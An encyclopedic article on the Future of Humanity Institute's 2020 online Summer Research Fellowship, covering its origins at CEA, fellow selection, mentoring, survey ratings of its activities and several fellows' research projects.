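# The Future of Humanity Institute's Summer Research Fellowship

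## How the fellowship began, moved online and ended

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford ran the Summer Research Fellowship, a six-week programme, in the summer of 2020. Students and early-career researchers worked on questions about humanity's long-term future, most of them with a mentor from FHI or a similar organisation. Their subjects included the governance of artificial intelligence, vaccine development and moral philosophy.

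FHI took over the fellowship in 2020 from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a non-profit with an office in Oxford, which had run a smaller version there in 2018 and 2019. FHI advertised the programme as a summer in Oxford but had to hold it online because of the Covid-19 pandemic. FHI did not open applications for 2021, and the institute closed in April 2024.

### The institutions behind it

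The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005, initially for three years. It brought together philosophers, mathematicians, computer scientists and economists. One of its main subjects was existential risk, the possibility that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses its long-term potential. FHI also studied how present actions affect the very long-term future, a field it called macrostrategy. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at the institute, wrote its history after it closed, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). In his account, FHI had three salaried researchers besides the director in its early years and worried constantly about money. Two grants from the foundation Open Philanthropy, £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, changed that. Just before the pandemic, FHI had around forty staff, plus a "rotating cast of interns, summer fellows, and academic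 visitors".

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) supports effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find and carry out the most effective ways of doing good. *CEA's 2019 Annual Review* listed four main activities, none of them research: helping local groups, holding conferences, running an online forum, and looking after the health of the community. But CEA and FHI were close neighbours, and CEA's operations staff also did some of FHI's administrative work.

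FHI's Research Scholars Programme (RSP) linked the two summer programmes. It began in 2018 under the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, and it paid early-career researchers a salary for two years while leaving most of their time free for projects of their own choosing. According to Sandberg, FHI created it because the many applicants for its ordinary jobs often seemed to staff too attached to narrow topics and not interested enough in connecting their research with anyone else's. On its *Research Scholars Programme* page, FHI offered scholars the chance to mentor summer fellows and credited them with having run or co-run both CEA's fellowship of 2019 and "FHI's inaugural Summer Research Fellowship, 2020".

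### Two summers in Oxford

CEA's 2018 fellowship lasted six weeks. CEA, FHI and the Global Priorities Institute, another Oxford research institute, then shared an office, so the fellows could talk informally to the staff of all three. Max Daniel, one of the fellows, recalled the programme a year later in a comment on *My experience on a summer research programme* (2019), an essay by Jaime Sevilla, who was a fellow in 2019.

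Daniel called his experience mixed. He liked the intellectual autonomy and the conversations in the office, but he "often felt lonely and isolated" and would have liked more supervision on one of his two projects. He had to apply to the Research Scholars Programme before the summer began, and he received an offer early in the fellowship. He later thought that working at CEA or FHI for a few weeks first would have helped him decide whether to accept. This is one person's account, but the other fellows also complained that six weeks was too short.

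Daniel, who had been a dissatisfied participant, directed the 2019 programme with Rose Hadshar, and they redesigned it. Hadshar had been project manager of FHI's Research Scholars Programme since autumn 2018, so FHI's people were already running the fellowship a year before it carried FHI's name, although it still belonged to CEA. They asked the 2018 fellows what had gone wrong and consulted staff who had run earlier versions. They then lengthened the programme to eight weeks and took eleven fellows from about ninety applicants.

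Most of their other changes addressed Daniel's own complaints. The directors gave every fellow a mentor, planned activities to make the group more open and collaborative, and arranged for fellows to introduce themselves and their projects to the rest of the office, so that nobody had to rely on chance meetings. They also decided not to use the summer as a job trial. Daniel saw a place for internships that help organisations pick future employees, but he thought the relaxed atmosphere of 2019 would have been impossible if the fellows had believed they were being assessed. He wanted people to find out whether this kind of research suited them. Many would be returning to university in the autumn and could not have taken a job anyway.

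Sevilla, whose essay describes the fellows' days, was finishing a bachelor's degree in mathematics and computer science when a similar programme rejected him and suggested he apply. He sent a CV and a non-binding research proposal, and had a twenty-minute interview. The other fellows included students of biology and international relations, and generalist researchers who worked on biological and nuclear risks.

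Fellows had few obligations. They met once a week to report on their progress and took turns giving short presentations. The organisers put other activities and some prompts for socialising into a shared calendar, and opened the office's internal seminars and workshops to the fellows. Each fellow chose a topic, with advice from a mentor if they wanted it. Most spent the first weeks choosing and the rest of the summer studying one subject in depth. Sevilla instead pursued many short projects at once, which he described as probably a bit unusual. Some fellows wrote nothing for publication and used the time to explore.

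Sevilla created much of the structure of his fellowship himself. He arranged to talk with his mentor for ten minutes every day, which the programme did not require. The talks gave him a little advice and made him say what he planned to do that day. He booked rooms full of whiteboards, where he worked through ideas that confused him with other fellows and researchers. He posted questions and drafts on the office's Slack, where both staff and fellows replied. He ran a workshop on choosing research priorities and organised a daily forecasting exercise. He also attended a writing workshop led by Cotton-Barratt and a workshop on independent research led by a fellow. He remembered a Nerf gun fight as a highlight.

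Sevilla's account is cheerful, which may be partly because he wanted to encourage readers to apply for programmes like this one, and because both directors gave him feedback on the essay before he published it. Someone who needed more direction might have found the same eight weeks difficult. Daniel admitted that he and Hadshar had not always found a mentor who knew the fellow's subject. He helped two of the fellows he mentored himself to contact outside experts, but he doubted that a handful of such conversations was worth as much as regular supervision from a specialist.

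Still, Sevilla's account shows that much of the programme's value, for him, came from being in the building, where the whiteboards, seminars and researchers with time to talk were already in place when the fellows arrived. A year later, fellows could not use the building.

### FHI takes over, and the pandemic intervenes

After the 2019 round, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) wanted to stop running the fellowship, possibly because it wanted fewer projects. In its review of that year, CEA wrote that it had accumulated projects over several years and now wanted to do fewer of them well. By early 2020 it had stopped considering new awards under one of its grant schemes and was thinking of spinning off Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to charity. The review does not mention the fellowship, so this reason is a plausible guess.

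Hadshar and a new co-organiser, Eliana Lorch, decided in January or February 2020 to take on the programme at FHI, and opened applications on 19 February. According to *Future of Humanity Institute launch its 2020 Summer Research Fellowship* (2020), a summary posted eight days later by the news aggregator Live Forever Club, fellows would be in Oxford from 13 July to 21 August, with some flexibility, and receive a "generous stipend" towards living expenses. FHI could also arrange a few visas for exceptional applicants from outside the European Union. Applicants had to submit a research proposal of 300 to 500 words by 22 March.

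FHI's notice also appeared in *EA Organization Updates* (Gertler, 2020), a monthly round-up of news from organisations in the effective altruism movement. According to the notice, FHI expected to offer between six and twelve fellowships, about the size of the 2019 group. It would consider anyone from people who had not yet started university to those with a doctorate. Fellows would probably lead their own project, with support from a more experienced researcher, and produce a research article or something similar.

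The 2020 fellowship was two weeks shorter than its predecessor, but not because of the pandemic. In February, when FHI still expected to have the fellows in Oxford, it was already advertising a six-week fellowship from 13 July to 21 August.

Gertler posted the round-up on 15 March. FHI's notice in it does not mention Covid-19, although CEA announced earlier in the same post that it would postpone or cancel its main conference because of the disease. FHI's biosafety team had noticed the outbreak early in the year and warned colleagues to prepare to work from home. Sandberg dates the start of lockdown to about two weeks after 6 March, within days of the fellowship's deadline.

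Hadshar and Lorch continued the selection, reading applications in March and April, holding interviews in late April and making offers in early May. By their own account, they had plenty of ideas for a summer in Oxford but no clear picture of how to run one remotely, and not much enthusiasm for trying. Going remote did let them take more people than FHI's old offices could easily have held. Sandberg recalls desks in "every conceivable space" before the pandemic and says crowding peaked in October 2019.

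FHI had advertised the programme for at most twelve people but ended up with more than twice that number. In the July 2020 edition of *EA Organization Updates* (2020), published in August while the fellowship was still running, FHI reported 26 researchers and an end date of 21 August. Hadshar and Lorch, who ran the programme, later counted 27 fellows and gave the end date as 24 August. Their count is probably the better one, since they ran the programme and were writing after it ended. Monday 13 July to Friday 21 August is exactly six working weeks, and 24 August was the following Monday.

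FHI had several fellowships in these years, so "FHI fellow" or "summer fellow" can refer to more than one programme. The institute's *Open Positions at FHI* describes the Summer Research Fellowship as a stay of six to eight weeks, in a group, to work on anything related to the institute's interests. The separate Governance of AI Fellowship lasted three months, and its fellows studied how governments, companies and other institutions should manage advanced AI. Many people in the 2020 summer cohort worked on the same subject, which makes these two programmes especially easy to confuse. FHI's AI Alignment Fellowship brought in visitors for three months or more to study how to design AI systems that act in line with human aims. FHI was taking applications for that fellowship's summer 2020 places in the same month that it advertised the Summer Research Fellowship.

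In 2018 the Future of Humanity Institute also advertised paid internships in Oxford, lasting two and a half months or longer, for people with a background in machine learning, computer science or mathematics. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a different organisation, had its own summer research fellows in 2020, who worked on conflict and cooperation among advanced AI systems.

### No applications for 2021

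The programme ended with a notice on the Future of Humanity Institute's *Summer Research Fellowship* page that the fellowship would "not open for applications in 2021". The notice gave no reason, and FHI did not present it as the end of the programme, but invited readers to subscribe to its newsletter to hear when applications opened again. The page lists one cohort, from 2020.

FHI continued recruiting for its Research Scholars Programme for a while. In the summer of 2020 it was seeking a third group of about eight salaried scholars to begin in the spring of 2021. It later told prospective applicants that it expected to open another round during 2021, although the timetable was less certain than usual, partly because of the pandemic. The pandemic may also have contributed to the summer fellowship's disappearance, but it cannot be the whole explanation, since Hadshar and Lorch had just shown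 that the fellowship could run online.

FHI's larger problem by then was its badly damaged relationship with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which it was part of. In the closing statement on its website, FHI wrote that the Faculty had frozen its fundraising and hiring, starting in 2020. Sandberg describes the institute's last years as a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". He tells of an administrator who invented a joke unit of effort, the Oxford, equal to reading and writing 308 emails, which was the work it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the University had both approved it.

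The freeze may have made a second summer harder to arrange, and the dates allow a connection with the closed applications, but nobody involved gives it as the reason in these accounts. FHI's notice does not mention the freeze, and when Sandberg describes the damage it did, he writes about the loss of senior researchers and of a promising group of junior ones, not about the summer fellowship. A ban on hiring need not have covered summer fellows, who received stipends for six weeks and did not hold salaried posts. The timing is also uncertain, because neither account gives the month the freeze began, and FHI was still advertising salaried positions in August 2020. Lack of money is not an obvious explanation either, since much of Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant was never spent, which Sandberg attributes to the Faculty's limited capacity for hiring and to its freezes.

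They are also FHI's own accounts. Sandberg warns at the start that his history is neither unbiased nor complete, and the closing statement does not include the Faculty's reasons for its actions.

The Governance of AI Program, which the political scientist Allan Dafoe had joined FHI to set up in 2017, had become the institute's largest team. In 2021 it left the University and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). According to Sandberg, it left to escape the Faculty administration's restrictions. During the pandemic, FHI moved from Littlegate House, its home since the early years, to Trajan House. Many of the younger researchers who might have mentored another group of summer fellows went elsewhere. In late 2023 the Faculty decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff. FHI had promised news of fellowship applications on its website, but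 had not reopened them there when it closed on 16 April 2024.

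## Choosing fellows, finding mentors and running six weeks online

Hadshar and Lorch wanted the fellowship to help young people do more for the long-term future than they otherwise would. So they looked for high-potential applicants for whom six weeks on the programme would be better than their other plans. Nearly all the figures for 2020 come from the two organisers, who surveyed the fellows and mentors at the end and added their own impressions.

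### Selecting 27 fellows from about 300 applicants

Each applicant sent a CV and a research proposal of 300 to 500 words. The organisers used the proposal only to judge the applicant, and, as in 2019, fellows could work on something else once the programme began. Sevilla warned that writing a proposal can be daunting for people who have never had to come up with their own research ideas. He still thought it worth doing, because even rejected applicants learn something about whether research suits them.

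The Future of Humanity Institute published six criteria for assessing candidates:

- good judgment about which directions to pursue
- clear language, communication and thinking
- interesting and thoughtful ideas
- the ability to think and work independently
- intellectual ability and curiosity
- a research question relevant to improving the long-term future

Academic qualifications are not on the list, which fits FHI's willingness to consider people who had not yet started university. A short proposal gives some evidence on most of these points, but little about whether someone can work alone for six weeks. It also favours people who already know the field, and FHI wanted fellows to have relevant knowledge and understand its work.

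In *My experience on a summer research programme*, Sevilla thought his interviewers also cared whether applicants shared the aims of effective altruism. He thought they wanted to see how he approached self-directed research and whether he would fit the programme's culture. This was one candidate's guess about the 2019 round, and the 2020 interviews may have been different. Sympathy with effective altruism may have helped in 2020, but long involvement cannot have been required, since one fellow had had very little contact with the movement before the summer.

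About 300 people applied in 2020. Around twenty people at FHI helped to read the applications, and the organisers interviewed about 50 applicants, or 17%. The 27 fellows were 9% of applicants and a little over half of those interviewed. In 2019, 11 of about 90 applicants became fellows, or 12%. The fellowship rates count only people who took part. The organisers did not publish how many offers they made, so the acceptance rate for 2020 may be slightly higher than 9%.

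Applications had more than tripled since 2019, and moving online let the number of fellows grow almost as fast. The fellowship would have been far more selective in Oxford. With the six to twelve places it had advertised, FHI would have accepted between 2% and 4% of applicants.

Hadshar and Lorch had not expected so many promising applicants. They believed that the number of strong candidates had risen roughly in line with the total, but they published no scores that could confirm this. The pandemic probably explains little of the rise. Applications closed on 22 March, about when lockdown began, so most applicants had presumably planned on a summer in Oxford and had not yet lost their other summer plans. FHI's name may have attracted people who would not have applied to the Centre for Effective Altruism, but nobody seems to have asked applicants about this.

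The fellows ranged from undergraduates to postdoctoral researchers. Of the sixteen who allowed the organisers to publish their names, five were doctoral students (four of them in political science or international relations), four were master's students and four were undergraduates. The other three were a junior doctor, a medical doctor in training, and Nuño Sempere, an independent researcher and forecaster.

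Money may also have affected who could apply. Daniel wrote that CEA had paid its 2019 fellows, except for a very few it could not pay for legal reasons. Eight of the eleven rated the adequacy of their pay 4 or 5 out of 5, but only one fellow finished the summer with more savings, and three finished with less. Daniel concluded that the programme was much less accessible to people without a financial cushion than he would have liked. Fellows who could stay at home in 2020 did not have to pay for a summer in Oxford, which should have helped, although some had to work across awkward time zones.

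The organisers listed two mistakes in the selection. Hadshar spent too little time managing the person providing administrative support, which caused confusion and delays for applicants and organisers. The organisers also wrote that they would now make some selection decisions differently, and that in some of those cases they could have known better at the time. They understandably gave no details, since the people concerned could have recognised themselves, so it is unclear whether they regretted accepting some people, rejecting others, or both.

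### Finding and matching mentors

Hadshar and Lorch found 18 mentors for 24 of the fellows. The other three had no formal mentor, for various reasons. On its programme page, the Future of Humanity Institute described the mentor as a more experienced researcher from its own Research Scholars Programme, but the organisers recruited much more widely than that. The mentors were researchers and research managers from six organisations:

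- the Future of Humanity Institute
- the Global Priorities Institute
- the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge
- Open Philanthropy
- the AI company OpenAI
- the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California that works on technical AI safety

Two more people agreed to talk to a fellow occasionally, one at the Global Priorities Institute and one at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington.

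All the mentors were volunteers. Most met their fellows once a week for 30 to 60 minutes, and some had more than one fellow. The organisers could have found more mentors, as they had written only to people they knew instead of searching systematically. Even so, they think at least ten others they contacted would have agreed if a fellow had been working on the right topic. Finding someone who knew a particular fellow's subject was harder than finding someone willing to mentor. One mentor suggested involving mentors more in selecting fellows, which might have made matching easier.

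The organisers did not name the mentors, and the fellows' published work does not always identify them. In *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, Dorner (2021) acknowledged that he did part of the work as a summer fellow at FHI and thanked eleven people for conversations or feedback, but he did not call any of them his mentor. One was Danny Hernandez, whose earlier work on measuring progress in AI used a similar method. Fellows working remotely could evidently get advice from many people besides their assigned mentor.

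#### Subject expertise or personal fit

The organisers asked fellows how a different mentor might have supported them better. Eight wanted someone with more expertise in their subject. Four wanted more accountability, management or structure, and two wanted a more active mentor. Of the others, one asked for feedback on written work, one for firmer direction and one for more introductions.

The eight who wanted more expertise were mostly happy with their mentors. Six rated mentoring as very valuable and two as valuable. The organisers also asked fellows whether they would like to see their mentor advise others in future. Seven of the eight mostly gave 5 out of 5 and one gave 3, compared with an average of 4.77 among all fellows. Hadshar and Lorch concluded that subject expertise is nice to have but not essential.

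Daniel had put more weight on mentors' expertise in the fellow's field after the 2019 fellowship. In his comment on *My experience on a summer research programme*, he called mentors with that expertise a much "safer bet", although he thought it was far from enough to make a good mentor.

These views are largely compatible. Daniel's point was about risk, and most fellows could well do fine with a non-specialist mentor even if the disappointing cases are concentrated in this group. The 2020 survey cannot rule this out, because the organisers did not report separate results for fellows whose mentors were specialists. It also measured satisfaction, and a fellow can enjoy every meeting with a thoughtful mentor without finding out that a specialist would have known of a paper that already answered the question. That may not matter much to a fellow who mainly wants to learn whether research suits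 them, but it could waste half the summer for one who hopes to publish.

Siebe, a reader of Sevilla's essay, had objected more broadly that effective altruism organisations were young and had little experience of running programmes like this one, so a student might get better training and supervision from an internship elsewhere. Daniel agreed that inexperience was a drawback, but replied that friends of his had interned at established institutions, under people with decades of experience, and had come away frustrated by dull work or poor planning. He guessed that the 2019 fellows received significantly more mentoring than the typical academic intern but that, for all but one to four of them, it did not match the best that academia offers.

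Fellows rated mentoring highly in both years. In 2019, seven fellows called it very valuable, three valuable and one roughly neutral. Those answers average 1.55 out of 2 on the scale that Hadshar and Lorch used in 2020, when the average was 1.73. The difference is too small to show that mentoring improved, since it would disappear if two of the eleven fellows in 2019 had answered one step higher.

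Hadshar and Lorch also came to think that personal fit might matter a great deal. In two cases a fellow and mentor went on to do further paid work together, and the organisers had matched both pairs partly because they expected them to get on. They said they did not know how important this had been. Two cases are very few, and the organisers did not say how many other pairs they had matched on the same grounds with less success. Personal fit is still easy to consider when two possible mentors know the subject equally well.

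Two mentors wanted more advice and prompting on how to mentor. Individual mentors suggested templates for requesting feedback from fellows, reminders to introduce fellows to other people, and news of what had happened in the career-planning session. Daniel had reported "mixed success" in guiding mentors the year before, so the problem seems to have carried over to the 2020 programme.

### Running the programme online

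The Future of Humanity Institute reported in its update for January to March 2020 that all its staff were working from home. The organisers therefore had to schedule many meetings that the 2019 fellows could have had by walking down a corridor.

Before the programme began, the organisers sent fellows a document explaining its purpose and structure. They opened the fellowship with two sessions of an hour and a half each, because the fellows' time zones made a single meeting impossible, and held another pair at the end of the third week so that people could take stock. They also gave fellows optional templates for planning their project in the first week and reviewing it in the fifth.

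Each week, every fellow had a one-to-one conversation with another fellow, attended a check-in group with two to four others, and posted a short report on Slack on Monday about the past week, the coming one and any worries. Fellows could also attend most of FHI's seminars and research events, which took place once or twice a week. The organisers added about fourteen talks by existential risk researchers, some live and some pre-recorded. In the fifth week a collaborator ran a career-planning workshop, which about eight fellows attended.

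The organisers changed the times of several events at the last minute in the first week, when fellows were still finding their way around. They had also been slow to explain the schedule and what they expected of people. At the start of the programme they told fellows that a successful summer could take several forms, of which a finished paper was only one. They later wished they had said this before the programme began, when fellows were making their plans.

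#### How fellows rated each part

At the end of the programme, Hadshar and Lorch asked fellows to rate each part of it as harmful, roughly neutral, valuable or very valuable. They scored these answers as -1, 0, 1 and 2 and averaged them, so a score of 1 means that fellows on average rated that part valuable.

| Part of the programme | Form it took | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Mentoring | Roughly weekly meetings | 1.73 |
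| Introductions to FHI researchers | About 80 one-to-one conversations, arranged by Hadshar | 1.67 |
| One-to-ones between fellows | A new pairing each week | 1.44 |
| One-to-ones with the organisers | At least one for every fellow | 1.38 |
| Opening session | Two sittings of 90 minutes | 1.26 |
| Talk series | About 14 talks | 1.08 |
| Final presentations | 10 minutes each, plus 5 for questions | 1.00 |
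| Check-in groups | Weekly meetings of three to five fellows | 0.81 |
| Lightning talks | 5 minutes each, including questions | 0.76 |
| Weekly Slack check-in | A written post every Monday | 0.74 |
| Default online office | A shared virtual space | 0.06 |

The scores are probably too high. The organisers admitted that they had not thought about how to draw out negative feedback, for example by letting fellows answer anonymously or speak to someone who was not running the programme, so they expected a positive bias. The order of the items is probably more reliable than the scores themselves. The one-to-ones with the organisers may be an exception, because fellows were in effect telling Hadshar and Lorch whether they had enjoyed talking to them.

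The four parts with the highest scores were all one-to-one conversations. The introductions largely replaced the chance meetings that had happened in Oxford. The organisers arranged about three for each fellow, which took a lot of time. They suspected that some of the conversations never took place, but they thought the effort was worthwhile. They would also repeat their own one-to-ones with fellows, which took a lot of time too but revealed problems and helped them run the programme better.

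Events where people presented to a group worked less well. In the second week, each fellow gave a five-minute lightning talk, which included time for questions, to introduce a project. Many fellows spoke for too long and tried to cover too much, and Hadshar and Lorch blamed themselves for not explaining how to prepare. The organisers thought the talks might have been worth keeping with a better briefing, but on balance probably were not. They had similar doubts about the final presentations. Twenty-three fellows presented for fifteen minutes each, which comes to nearly six hours, not counting preparation.

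The talk series took a fair amount of effort to arrange, and the organisers never found a good way for fellows to watch the talks together, so if they ran it again they would either put much more work into it or drop it. FHI's ordinary seminars scored higher, at 1.29, and took almost no effort to share because they were already taking place.

The organisers thought the Monday posts on Slack were probably worth keeping despite their low score, since they took little time, nobody rated them as harmful, and they were one of the few ways for fellows in different check-in groups to hear about each other's work. One check-in group went badly, and without it the average score for the groups would have been 0.96. The organisers had sent out a survey in the second week to catch such problems, but few fellows replied and the organisers took no significant action. They later suggested that an organiser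 should visit every group once or check with each fellow individually. At least two of the groups kept meeting after the fellowship ended.

#### Slack, social life and the online office

Slack was less useful to the fellows than it had been to Sevilla in 2019. The organisers created a separate workspace for fellows and mentors because FHI's own Slack contained potentially sensitive information and they did not want to add too many new members to it. Mentors could choose whether to take part, and hardly any did. The workspace was useful for coordination, but fellows did not discuss research or socialise much there. Hadshar and Lorch still thought the separation had worked, since they could introduce fellows to FHI's researchers in other ways.

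The social side went better than the organisers had feared. They held a handful of events at the beginning, and fellows arranged more themselves. These scored 1.32, and eight fellows would have liked more. Nine fellows described the culture as warm, kind or friendly, and seven credited the example set by Hadshar and Lorch, who tried to speak openly. But one fellow found too much of an "in" culture around effective altruism and rationality. Two sometimes felt unwelcome, one in conversations that assumed more background in effective altruism than they had, and the other in discussion groups that fellows had organised.

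The default online office was the clearest failure. The organisers tried a shared virtual space for one day in the first week, then made it the default for the rest of the programme. They did little to connect it with other activities or with what fellows were already doing, and it stayed fairly inactive. Some fellows had been trying more energetically to set up their own online spaces, and the organisers believed the official one hindered those efforts.

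They did not explain how, but a plausible explanation is that a virtual office is only useful if other people are in it. Once the organisers had named an official one, fellows who wanted company would look there first, find it nearly empty and leave, while anyone who had built a livelier alternative would have to persuade the group to abandon the default. The score of 0.06 is almost exactly neutral, so the evidence for harm is the organisers' own view of what the fellows would otherwise have built. They still thought a very good online office could be very valuable, but that a cheap one might be worse than none.

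## What the fellows worked on and what came of it

By the organisers' approximate count, 13 of the 27 fellows in 2020 worked on AI governance, 5 on macrostrategy in a broad sense, 4 on biosecurity, 3 on technical AI safety and 2 on policy.

Several of the named fellows studied what it takes to build advanced AI. Christopher McDonald looked at 3D chips, which stack circuits in layers, and Joel Christoph studied where the semiconductor industry finds its skilled workers. Nicholas Emery tried to estimate an AI production function, a formula that relates progress in AI to inputs such as researchers and computing power. Others worked on relations between states. Kwan Yee Ng studied AI crash projects, in which a government would pour resources into building the technology quickly. Julia Voo studied international standards, and Morgan MacInnes studied how AI and population size affect military power.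 Jenny Xiao was still working on an article about national interests and the greater good when Hadshar and Lorch reviewed the programme.

Siddhanth Sharma, a junior doctor, worked on metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can detect a virus nobody was looking for. Nithin Sivadas studied the statistics of threats to historical civilisations, and Megan Kinniment reviewed research on why people give some beings more moral weight than others.

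### How much practice AI systems need

Florian Dorner, who had a master's degree in mathematics, used published data to study how quickly AI systems were getting better at learning from limited experience. He focused on deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns a task by trial and error, guided by a score. Researchers mostly test these systems on video games and simulations, where practice is much easier than in the real world, because a physical robot is slow and can break. A system that improves only because it plays a thousand times longer is therefore not much closer to working in a factory.

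For each algorithm, Dorner found how many samples, or steps of experience, it had needed to reach a fixed score, and defined its sample efficiency as one divided by that number. He read the numbers off training curves in earlier papers instead of rerunning the experiments. He then fitted an exponential curve to the best result known at the date of each paper. Papers that broke no record still counted, so a period of stagnation slowed the estimated trend.

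On a standard set of 57 Atari games, sample efficiency doubled every 10 to 18 months, depending on the target score. Dorner also looked at simulated control tasks, such as making a figure walk. Sample efficiency on these tasks doubled about every 11 months on average when the program received exact information about the simulation, and about every 5 months when it worked from images.

Dorner attributed roughly half of the progress on Atari to longer practice and the rest to better algorithms and more computing power. Between 2015 and the end of the decade, the most ambitious projects went from using 200 million frames per game, or 39 days of play, to 90 billion, or nearly 48 years. (Dorner writes 38.6 hours instead of 38.6 days, apparently by mistake.) The best median score doubled about every 12 months when researchers could use any number of frames, but only every 23 months when they kept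 to 200 million.

His trends cover the years up to 2020, and he pointed out that they make a poor forecast. If the trend on one walking task had continued, a program would have learned the task from a single sample within six and a half years, which he thought was most likely impossible. Some of the measured progress may also have been a one-off gain. Other researchers had gotten an existing algorithm to learn with less than a tenth of the practice just by adjusting its settings, so part of the trend could have come from people starting to care about efficiency. He also didn't measure progress on physical robots, because hardly anyone used the available robotics benchmarks. His paper therefore shows that systems were learning from less practice in simulations, but not how far this would carry over to robots, which were the reason the question was important.

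### Paying for vaccines that help against many viruses

Joshua Monrad, a master's student in health policy, and Jonas Sandbrink, a medical student at Oxford, worked on how to pay for vaccines against diseases that have not yet emerged. Their paper with Neil Cherian, *Promoting versatile vaccine development for emerging pandemics* (2021), starts from the fact that companies invest too little in these vaccines. Prevention tends to pay less than treatment, and nobody can guarantee steady demand for a vaccine against a disease that appears only occasionally.

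One established remedy is the advance purchase commitment, in which a funder promises to buy doses if a company develops a successful vaccine. This works badly for new epidemics, because a company that releases its vaccine early may stop the outbreak while it is small and so sell very few doses. Some economists had therefore proposed a reward based on the vaccine's value to society instead of the number of doses sold.

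Monrad, Sandbrink and Cherian thought that even this would leave a gap, because the funder would still be paying for one disease at a time, while some research helps against many. A vaccine platform, such as the mRNA technology used by Moderna and by BioNTech and Pfizer, lets developers target a new virus by changing only the part of the vaccine that corresponds to it. Research on a prototype pathogen, a virus chosen to represent its family, can speed up work on its relatives. A company captures only a little of this wider benefit, so the more uses a platform has, the stronger the case for public money.

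Their main example is MERS, a coronavirus disease with fewer than 3,000 reported cases between 2012 and 2019, most of them in Saudi Arabia. In 2019 a funder looking only at MERS would have had little reason to spend heavily on it. But researchers working on MERS and related viruses had already found two small changes that hold the spike protein in the right shape for a vaccine, and several companies used those changes in their Covid-19 vaccines. An early human trial of a MERS vaccine also provided safety data that helped the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine enter large trials sooner.

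The authors wanted funders to add the value of such spillovers to their prizes. For instance, a prize could be larger for the first late-stage trial to show that a particular platform works. They also wanted companies to earn a competitive return for reaching earlier milestones, even if no licensed product followed.

MERS is a persuasive example partly because everyone now knows that another coronavirus caused the next pandemic. In 2019 a funder would have had to choose between many families of viruses without knowing which would cause a pandemic, and research on most of them might never have had such wide benefits. The authors admit that the spillovers would be hard to value exactly, and they do not say how much larger the prizes should be. They also present the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, a major funder of epidemic vaccines, as a model, and it appears among their own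 affiliations. Still, their basic point holds even if MERS was a lucky choice, because a funder that counts only the benefit against one disease will undervalue research that helps against several.

Monrad and colleagues published the paper in *npj Vaccines*, a specialist journal from the publisher of *Nature*. A reader commenting on the organisers' review wrongly said that it had appeared in *Nature* itself.

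### A prize for work on dangerous research

Pandemic research can also create risks, and Monrad and Sandbrink wrote about these that same summer with Sriharshita Musunuri, an undergraduate at Stanford. They entered their paper in a competition for students and young professionals run by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. The subject in 2020 was how to reduce biosecurity risks from Covid-19 and future outbreaks. Fourteen judges chose their paper as the winner among entries from ten countries. NTI had offered each member of the winning team up to $2,500.

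Their entry was about dual-use research, which is legitimate research that someone could misuse to cause harm. In *Widening the Framework for Regulation of Dual-Use Research*, Sandbrink, Musunuri and Monrad compared the number of Covid-19 papers from each country with that country's score for dual-use oversight in the Global Health Security Index. Six of the ten countries producing the most papers scored zero: China, Italy, India, Germany, Spain and France. The United States had the highest score of the ten, but its government had funded only about a tenth of the American papers, so federal rules did not necessarily cover the rest.

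These figures include all kinds of Covid-19 research, much of it harmless, so they show where national oversight was weak but not how much dangerous work took place there. Sandbrink and colleagues' stronger point was that by the time a journal considers whether a paper is too dangerous to print, the researchers have done the work and may have shared it in talks or online drafts. Sandbrink's team therefore wanted funders to assess the risks before awarding a grant. They also wanted stronger norms among scientists and a broader definition of dual-use research, since the American one covered only 15 listed agents and seven categories of experiment.

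One paper calls for more money for new vaccine platforms, but the other warns that some research on those platforms could help people with bad intentions. To address this risk, the vaccine paper suggests that funders offer larger rewards for safer approaches.

The prize is the clearest example of a result the fellowship caused. Hadshar and Lorch wrote that the collaboration would not have happened without the programme, where its members met. Two years later, Monrad wrote about the work on the Effective Altruism Forum under the username jtm. *Participate in the Next Generation for Biosecurity Competition* (jtm, 2022) recalls that he was reluctant to enter during a busy summer until Sandbrink talked him into it. The paper took the three of them about 45 to 65 hours in total, and they later published a heavily revised version in the journal *mBio*.

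### How a movement should use its money and people

Nuño Sempere asked how a social movement such as effective altruism should divide its resources over time. His mentor was Phil Trammell, who had studied when patient philanthropists should spend their money. A movement can spend its money on direct work, such as distributing malaria nets, spend it on recruiting, or invest it to spend later. Its members can do direct work, recruit others, or take ordinary jobs and donate part of their pay, which effective altruists call earning to give.

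Sempere treated this as a mathematical problem of finding the plan with the greatest total benefit over all future time. In his model, investments grow at a fixed rate. Membership falls as people die or lose interest and rises with recruitment, but doubling the money and effort spent on recruiting brings in less than twice as many people. Without that assumption, a movement that could recruit cheaply would do best to put everything into recruiting and would grow explosively.

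In his first draft, from September 2020, the best plan resembled a Ponzi scheme. The number of people doing direct work kept growing, but their share of the movement shrank towards zero, because the best way to get more direct work done was to keep recruiting. The shift was extremely slow. In one of his examples, spending on recruitment grew by 5.96% a year and spending on direct work by 5.94%, so the ratio between them would take about 3,500 years to double. In the short term, nearly everyone in his simulation earned money for the movement.

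*A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building* (Sempere and Trammell, 2021) changed some of these results. In the new model, membership levelled off in the long run. Nearly all spending still eventually went to one activity, but that could be recruitment or direct work, depending on where money could better substitute for people.

These results apply to what the authors call a patient movement, one for which

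δ < r − γη

Here r is the return on investments, γ is the growth rate of workers' productivity, and η measures how quickly additional direct work loses value. The discount rate, δ, combines any preference for sooner over later with the yearly risk that the movement loses its money, drifts from its values or falls victim to a global catastrophe. With the draft's example values (6% for r, 3% for γ and 1.1 for η), a movement is patient if δ is below 2.7%. Sempere had used 0.5%. If the yearly risk alone were 3%, the results would not cover the movement.

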